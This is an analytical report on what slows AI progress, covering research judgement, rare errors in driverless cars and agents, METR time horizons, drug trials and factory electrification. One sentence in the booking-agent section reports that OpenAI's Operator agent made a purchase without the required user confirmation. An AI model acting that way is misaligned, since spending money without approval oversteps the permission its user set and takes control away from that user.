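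Models failed at research tasks mostly because of poor judgement. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This weakness is especially serious for automation, because a model that cannot identify the better of two reports has no good way to improve its own.

The results come from one organisation, whose staff were judging systems that might replace them. The gap is not fixed, since the best average rose by 17 points in a month. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor had in October, so a better model does not automatically do better research.

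TASTE, a 2026 study by Baig, Joren and Benton, specifically tested the skill of choosing what to work on. Models picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model did little better than chance. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

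TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than correctness. The experts' agreement with each other was far from perfect, and a model with unusual but sound judgement would score badly. A better test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, but that would take months and a great deal of money. This difficulty is part of the bottleneck, because developers cannot easily train models on a skill that is slow and expensive to measure.

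### Where AI research falls between the two

AI research shares some features with both kinds of work. A program can check whether a new design learns faster or a piece of code uses less memory, but not whether a line of research is worth starting. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes improving AI. Williams thinks the same ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

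Even the measurable part of AI research is harder to check than a proof. Lean can reject a wrong step almost immediately, whereas a large training run occupies many chips for weeks. A design that does well in a small experiment may also fail in a large one, while a correct proof stays correct. Mathematicians have had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but AI researchers have no list of exact questions whose answers would produce a better system.

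Still, mathematics involves choosing steps as well as checking them. Claude had to decide which of countless valid steps were worth taking in its search for the 3-SAT algorithm, and nobody told it where to look. This suggests that models can learn to choose good directions when they eventually find out whether a choice worked. AI companies also find out whether their research produced a better model, but they complete far fewer research projects than a model can complete proofs, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

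Trying more options can also make up for poor judgement. Suppose a research project requires five choices, each between two directions, and researchers can tell whether it succeeded only at the end. Someone who chooses correctly 77% of the time gets all five right in 27% of projects, while someone who chooses correctly 60% of the time does so in 8%. A company could instead try all 32 combinations. In mathematics that mainly requires running the model for longer, but in AI research it could take up to 32 times as many experiments on scarce chips.

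## Driverless cars, AI agents and rare errors

An AI system searching for a proof can fail thousands of times and still be useful, because a checker discards the failed attempts. But a driverless taxi has to get almost every trip right the first time. A system can therefore improve greatly on average and still be too unreliable to run without supervision.

Small error rates matter most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ.

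| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a system averages 99% per step because it gets every step wrong in one job out of a hundred and every step right in the others. It would finish 99% of its jobs, however long they were. Retrying would not help with the remaining 1%, because a system that misunderstands a situation fails every time. AI agents fall between this extreme and fully independent errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

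A system can also become more reliable by correcting its mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, and notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it does as well as a system that is right 99.9% of the time. This works only for mistakes it can undo, so it helps an agent that has written a bad line of code but not a car that has already crashed.

### From demonstrations to a taxi service

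Driverless cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a technology whose progress depended on slow use in the real world. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google started its driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009.

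The forecasts that followed were far too optimistic. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the company's driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Tesla chief executive Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the general public only in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

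In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team for about five years, explained why driverless cars have taken so long. He had taken a faultless ride in one of Google's cars about a decade earlier, but a system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine of reliability. He said that each further nine, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team had added two or three nines while he was there. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.9999% would take roughly 8 to 12 years. This estimate rests on one engineer's recollection rather than measurement, and AI that does more of the engineering could shorten the time.

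Some of the work is hard to shorten, because rare errors take a lot of driving to find. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less often than a rate *f*, a developer needs about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{f}\approx\frac{3}{f}$$

trials without a failure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this reasoning in 2016. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe.

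### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company doesn't disclose its exact fleet size, but Bloomberg's estimates for each city, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

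California publishes more detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state from July to September. At that rate, they would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about two years.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data. The count includes any contact, however minor, so it cannot be compared with police records of human crashes. Waymo's own studies have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

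Waymo's remote staff still assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. There were around 800 assists for each collision. The rate of assistance per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Remote help lets Waymo run a service before it has solved every rare situation, as long as the car detects that it is stuck and can stop safely.

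### Which delays came from rare errors

Rare errors best explain the slow progress of driverless cars before 2020. Companies had test cars and, in states such as Arizona, permission to drive them, but they could not trust the software enough to remove the safety driver.

Rare errors can also cause regulatory delays. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state said the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in 2024.

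Since 2020, other limits have mattered more to Waymo's growth. In August 2026 California approved its expansion across 18 counties, up from five in its previous filing, but Waymo said it would expand gradually. It also opens cities in stages. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), it opened its Dallas service to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August, before it had begun fully driverless testing on the city's freeways. Across California, Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months, and rides in July and August were about 9% below June's.

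A shortage of vehicles probably wasn't the main limit in California that summer. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48% of their miles there without a passenger, and Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. Waymo also opened its new Ojai vans to all riders in three cities in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

Waymo maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there, but this also looks like a modest obstacle in cities where it already operates. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), although preparing them may have taken much longer. A better driving system would have shortened the wait before 2020 but would do less to speed up this kind of expansion.

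### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons show a similar gap between what AI agents can sometimes do and what they can do dependably. METR fits a curve to an agent's results on software tasks of different lengths and uses it to estimate the task lengths at which the agent would succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
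| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026, first estimate) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At least 5 |

The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon*. If agents made errors at a constant rate per hour of work, the ratio would be 3.1. The measured ratios are larger, probably because some tasks are much harder for AI than their length suggests. For instance, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, but reliably solved only four.

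The 50% horizons for the strongest models are very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, which is so wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight or 20 hours. The 80% horizons are probably steadier because METR has more tasks of those lengths, though METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests they may be about 20% too low.

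The 80% horizon grew more than sevenfold between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, in about eight months. This supports the fast view, since the 50% horizon grew about as quickly. But an agent that fails one time in five still needs supervision. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

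If METR's curve also holds at those higher rates, each extra nine takes a fixed amount of time, much as Karpathy described. For a doubling time *D* and a ratio *R* between the 50% and 80% horizons, reaching the same task length with one more nine takes about

$$D\cdot\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4}\cdot\log_2 R$$

With a doubling every four months, this comes to 16 months for a ratio of 5.2 and 25 months for a ratio of 14. Three more nines would then take four to six years. This is much faster than driverless cars have progressed, but slow compared with *AI 2027*, in which AI research transforms itself within months.

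The calculation is rough because nobody has tested the curve in that range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the curve down to the short tasks at which an agent might succeed 99% of the time is therefore risky.

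Progress on METR's tasks may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's data implied, so the gap between tests and work widened. METR's updated November plot, which includes longer and more open-ended tasks, still shows exponential growth in some abilities, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

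### Measuring reliability separately from ability

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their Princeton colleagues tried to measure reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set involved web browsing and working with files, and the other simulated airline customer service, with refunds, cancellations and booking changes. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

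Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the more open-ended ones. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. They coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when someone phrased the same request differently. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less.

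Models have become better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the open-ended tasks they have not become noticeably better at identifying which of their attempts failed. Some of the newest models are worse at this. Waymo's cars get through many situations they can't handle alone by requesting help, but an agent that can't detect its failures can't determine when to do so.

The headline result depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, they score consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and if it improves to succeeding half the time, its score falls to 0. They chose this definition to separate reliability from accuracy, but someone who wants a job done would prefer an agent that succeeds half the time to one that always fails. They also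 left safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide rare but severe failures, though recent models improved markedly on safety. The study is good evidence that accuracy does not guarantee dependability, but weaker evidence that agents have become little more useful.

### Booking a flight to Paris

The signatories of the joint statement would not have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Companies now sell agents for such errands. According to Fortune, OpenAI made Dots, which can browse the web and buy things through a user's accounts, available to subscribers on its $20 monthly plan in December 2026. Nobody appears to have published an independent measure of how often Dots complete a purchase or booking correctly.

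Evidence from other agents is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues note that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, made a purchase in 2025 without the required user confirmation. In their airline tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, although the newest models had the fewest violations overall. Those agents worked with a simulated database, which is easier to use than a real booking site with menus and pop-ups.

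The test was also too small to be conclusive. After discarding tasks with errors, Rabanser and colleagues had 26 airline tasks, or 130 runs per model under normal conditions. Even if a model had completed all 130, and the runs had been independent, this would show only that it fails less than about 2.3% of the time. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 bookings would take about 3,000 successes in a row. An organisation could do that in a few weeks with refundable tickets, whereas Waymo needs years of driving to show something similar about road deaths.

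The prediction therefore remains open, with three years to go. It is also weak. The signatories said only that failure would not surprise them, so a reliable agent in 2027 would not prove them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also expected AI to be useful wherever a person can reasonably check its work. A traveller who looks at the itinerary before paying will notice a mistaken flight to London, so booking agents can become popular well before they are dependable enough to work alone.

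### Finding rare errors and fixing them

On the normal-technology view, developers find many rare errors only by putting a system to use, because they can't write tests for situations they haven't imagined. Waymo's California fleet would encounter a one-in-ten-million-mile situation about three times a quarter, and a one-in-a-billion-mile situation about once every seven and a half years.

Proponents of the fast view reply that a capable system does not need to have encountered every situation before. A person who has never seen a horse on a motorway still knows to slow down. The driverless cars of the 2010s had little general reasoning, so their history may be a poor guide to later systems. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* supports this reply. It attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

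Software also has an advantage over human drivers because one correction can reach every copy. Waymo did not have to start again in each new city. But copies also share flaws, and developers have to check that correcting one error does not introduce another.

The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that higher average ability does not by itself make a system dependable. An agent that fails after a harmless change of wording does not yet have the general understanding that the fast view relies on. There is less evidence that dependability always takes decades. A company needs years to build a large fleet of cars, but it can start a million software agents as soon as it has the chips and the customers. If the agents make a million bookings a day, a one-in-a-million error appears about once a day, and most such errors cost money and don't kill anyone. Driverless cars are a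 better guide to surgery or power grids, where a failed trial can kill someone.

AI research is at the end of this range where errors matter least. If an agent completes a day-long programming task half the time, and an automatic test shows which attempts worked, the company needs two attempts on average for each success. A taxi that completed half its trips would be worthless. Rare errors therefore limit the automation of AI research much less than they limited driverless cars. The dangerous errors in research are those that no test catches, such as a bug that makes a poor training method look good and misdirects months of later experiments.

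## New medicines and the time that experiments take

An AI agent can retry a programming task within minutes, but a company testing whether a medicine works has to give it to patients and wait, because nobody can yet calculate what a new molecule will do in the human body. If external bottlenecks hold AI back anywhere, they should do so in drug development.

### The path from target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, whose activity researchers hope to change. They look for a drug that acts on it, test the drug in cells and animals, and then test it in people in three phases. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the laboratory figures in the table in 2010. The figures for trials and review come from the trade group BIO and cover 2011 to 2020.

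| Stage | Typical length | Share that fails | How AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 49% | Shorten most of the work |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 31% | Predict some failures in advance |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in dozens of people | 2.3 years | 48% | Supply better-behaved molecules |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 71% | Choose better targets |
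| Phase 3: proof of benefit, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 42% | Speed up recruitment and analysis |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 9% | Speed up the paperwork |

The whole path to a new medicine takes about 16 years, and about 3% of projects reach the end. Cancer drugs do worse than average in trials. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, fewer than 5% get through all three phases.

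AI has helped most at the start of drug development. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, report that it may shorten the search for targets and first candidate molecules by 30% to 70%, but that a drug entering trials still has only about an 8% to 12% chance of approval. If AI made the 4.5-year search instant, the remaining stages would still take 11.5 years, so by Amdahl's law the whole process would be only 1.4 times as fast.

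Reducing failures would help more. If better targets doubled the success rate in phase 2, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although each medicine would take as long as before.

### Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine

A vaccine can be developed and authorised in less than a year when money is plentiful and regulators move quickly. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Moderna's vaccine 342 days later, on December 18.

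| Dates in 2020 | Days | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 to 13 | 2 | Designing the vaccine |
| January 13 to February 24 | 42 | Manufacturing and checking the first batch |
| February 24 to March 16 | 21 | Regulatory clearance and preparing the first trial |
| March 16 to July 27 | 133 | Testing safety, dose and immune response; preparing phase 3 |
| July 27 to October 22 | 87 | Recruiting 30,000 volunteers |
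| October 22 to November 30 | 39 | Waiting for infections and safety data |
| November 30 to December 18 | 18 | Regulatory review |

A perfect designer would have saved two days. The design took only two days because scientists had already learned, through years of research on a related virus, MERS, how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

Several of the waits overlapped. The US government paid Moderna to expand manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so large-scale production added little delay. Recruiting trial volunteers took almost three months, partly because Moderna slowed it to enrol more people from ethnic minorities.

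For biological reasons, no volunteer could contribute a result in the first six weeks. The two doses were 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least 14 days after the second. The trial then had to continue until enough people caught the virus. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, which showed that the vaccine was about 94% effective. The virus was spreading fast in the United States that autumn. If infections had been half as common, collecting the same number of cases would have taken about twice as long.

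The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data on half the volunteers after their second dose. This rule had a biological reason, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

### AI-designed medicines in late 2026

Most AI-designed medicines are developed without the urgency of a pandemic. The best-known is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate its structure. Insilico's developers report in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that, with their AI tools, it takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for development, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

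*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the phase 2a trial. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, the trial had 71 patients at 21 sites in China. They took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit, how much air a patient could forcefully breathe out, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Drug Discovery and Development reports that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

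The result is promising but weak, because the 71 patients were split into four groups of about 18, and chance could account for much of the difference. Insilico has therefore begun a phase 3 trial with 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes it as the first phase 3 trial for a drug with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-generated structure. Each patient takes rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on September 9, so the trial could not finish before September 2027 even if every patient had started that day. The year of treatment alone lasts almost as long as Insilico's average AI-led search for a molecule.

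Across the industry, AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase 1 trials but no better than usual in phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at making molecules but not noticeably better at understanding disease.

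These numbers are too small to be conclusive. With 4 successes in 10, the true phase 2 rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result is stronger, but the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues point out that most AI projects have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If the phase 1 gain is real and nothing else changes, about 13% of drugs entering trials would be approved instead of 8%.

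### How far binding is from a medicine

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that a general-purpose model could design proteins that bind to a chosen target. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the laboratory company Onava made 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and that 35 (10.9%) bound to one of five human proteins. Eighteen of the 35 bound to the same target, and only one bound to the hardest target. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but specialised models filled in the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test.

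凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) contrasts this with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though the rates are hard to compare because some targets are much harder than others. In August, Anthropic's Claude models had instead run existing specialised programs for 24 to 48 hours, without human input into the designs, and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear results. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) puts the hit rates at roughly 22% to 35% and credits Claude with coordinating the tools, not with a new understanding of proteins.

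A hit rate of 11% is good enough for finding a binder. If every design had that chance independently, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of at least one hit. Horsman guesses that Anthropic's laboratory tests cost over $100,000, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) counts 1,320 designs, which would be about $75 or more each. At that price, frequent failure is acceptable, much as it is when AI searches for a proof, but nobody can run hundreds of phase 2 trials in the hope that a few succeed.

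To become a medicine, a binder has to attach firmly enough to its target, change what the target does, survive in the body, reach the right tissue, and avoid harming the patient or provoking an immune reaction. It also has to be possible to manufacture. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on binding strength, potency or toxicity.

AI can move some of these problems into the laboratory. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) describes AI-designed antibodies that bound strongly and caused little immune reaction in tests on samples from human donors. The antibodies still needed animal studies and clinical trials.

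### Amodei's argument for a compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the best-known argument that AI could greatly speed up medicine despite these obstacles. He proposed asking how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence". A laboratory that has run out of data, or has to wait for cells to grow, may gain little from a cleverer scientist, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

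He thinks the returns in biology are limited at first but still large. His main evidence is that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many of these discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

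Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He imagines AI as a scientist who plans experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, not just a tool for analysing existing data. He also expects AI to find ways around some obstacles over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

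He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both can mean 100 years of progress per year, but the longer period leaves more time for experiments that must be done in sequence. Suppose a discovery takes five experiments, each lasting a year and depending on the one before. With enough laboratories, a million AI scientists could make a thousand such discoveries in five years, but they could not complete any of them in one year.

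The evidence about past discoveries is suggestive, but it leaves out the ideas that looked as promising as CRISPR and failed, so good ideas look easier to recognise than they were. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money and better colleagues, which makes a second discovery more likely regardless of their skill.

The forecast depends even more on faster trials. Drugs take an average of ten and a half years to go from phase 1 to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would not reach patients within the decade. Amodei assumes about one year and a few attempts per drug. He notes that mRNA vaccines took nine months, which is correct counting from the first human dose, and thinks two months would have been possible. But each volunteer needed six weeks before the main analysis could count an infection, so a two-month schedule would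 have left less than three weeks for everything else. Regulators could have shortened the trials by accepting evidence of protection after a single dose or by allowing researchers to infect volunteers deliberately, but either would have meant more risk or less certainty.

Khairil and colleagues give the sceptical side more recent evidence. AI has so far sped up discovery without clearly improving success in late trials, which shows that faster design alone is not enough. This does not refute Amodei, because his timeline starts only when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Today's drugs came from much weaker systems.

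### Which waits could disappear

Some experiments take a long time because the biological processes they study are slow. An immune response takes weeks, scar tissue builds up over months, and ageing takes decades. Amodei concedes that if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then.

Other delays come from rules and institutions. The FDA reviewed Moderna's application in 18 days, while the average review takes more than a year, so most of the usual review time is not physically necessary. Governments could hire more reviewers or let AI check the data. They could also approve drugs on less evidence, but then more patients would take drugs that do not work.

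Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, and the statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

$$16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

patients in each group, where *d* is the average benefit and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. If the benefit is a fifth of *s*, each group needs 400 patients. If it is as large as *s*, 16 are enough. A much better drug would therefore shorten recruitment enormously. It would not shorten a year of treatment if regulators want to know what happens after a year.

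Better measurements can also shorten trials. A change in lung function appears long before a difference in deaths, so trials of rentosertib measure breathing. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. Researchers need long trials to find out which early signs they can trust before they can use those signs to shorten later trials.

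Laboratory robots that work 168 hours a week instead of 40 can run about four times as many short experiments, but they can't speed up a cell culture that needs two weeks. Their results also need checking. Researchers at A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 planned materials in 17 days, but outside chemists then disputed whether any of them were new.

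Simulation could save the most time, because it could replace the experiment itself. It already helps researchers choose which proteins to make. However, Khairil and colleagues note that even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has difficulty predicting how proteins move and change in the body. To replace a trial, a simulation would have to predict a drug's effects on a whole patient, and developers would need a great deal of data from real patients to know when to trust the prediction.

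### Why AI research may be different

AI researchers face few of these waits. They test their ideas on computers, can repeat a failed experiment without harming anyone, and don't need a regulator's permission for most of their work. Fifteen months passed between the publication of rentosertib's phase 2a results and the first dose in phase 3. During about eight of those months, the leading AI models' 80% time horizon on software tasks grew more than sevenfold.

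Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but argues in a footnote that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that he gives no reason for AI to stay near the level of the best humans for 5 to 10 years. The objection is fair, because slow cell cultures and clinical trials limit what AI can achieve in medicine without limiting how capable it becomes. To support the claim in his footnote, Amodei would need to identify a bottleneck inside AI research itself. The closest equivalent to a clinical trial in AI research is a full-size training run, which can take months, but a company can often shorten it by using more chips.

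## Adoption of AI by firms and the precedent of electricity

Even once a product works, its buyers have to change how they operate, and this can take longer than inventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's spread with that of electric motors in American factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) used the same history to explain why companies were buying computers without becoming measurably more productive. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s.

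### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

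At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. From the 1890s many of them gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total production costs.

The big gains came from putting a motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes and build lighter roofs. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Disappointed owners may have been less keen to report their results.

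| Year | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Yearly growth in output per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 1.3% (to 1909) |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.1% (to 1919) |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 5.6% (to 1929) |
| 1929 | 78% | 2.0% (to 1937) |

Electricity's share of factory power rose from almost nothing to half while productivity grew no faster than before. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that owners had little reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–1917, and firms then built new single-storey factories during the investment boom of the 1920s. Few architects and engineers knew how to design such factories, and they learned slowly, one site at a time.

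The surge had causes other than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David linked only about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity to electric motors. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* uses new estimates for 1899 to 1941 and rejects the claim that growth spread from one dominant technology such as electricity. The precedent is therefore good evidence that reorganisation takes decades, but weaker evidence that a surge follows.

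### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also hide gains that companies have already started to build. Economists measure total factor productivity as the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not explain:

$$g_A = g_Y - s_K\,g_K - s_N\,g_N$$

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a company adopting a major new technology spends a lot of staff time redesigning processes and training people. Productivity statistics count that time as an input but mostly leave out what it creates.

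Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the company takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganise. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company has created something valuable. The next year all 100 workers are back in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, although the company makes only 10% more than it did at the start. On a graph, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, like a J.

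Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once they counted hidden investment linked to research, software and computers. AI still accounted for little of the difference. The theory is hard to test early on, because a technology that fails also begins with costs and no visible gains.

One test is whether early adopters later pull ahead. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to US factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower productivity at first. A method meant to isolate AI's causal effect gave a loss of about 44%, though only for factories on the margin of adopting it. Surviving adopters later grew faster on average. The early losses reflected real disruption as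 well as gaps in the statistics, since stocks of unfinished goods grew and factories cut staff. The data end in 2022, so they cover prediction systems such as machine vision and not today's agents.

### How far AI has spread

AI has reached individuals much faster than it has changed companies. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land.

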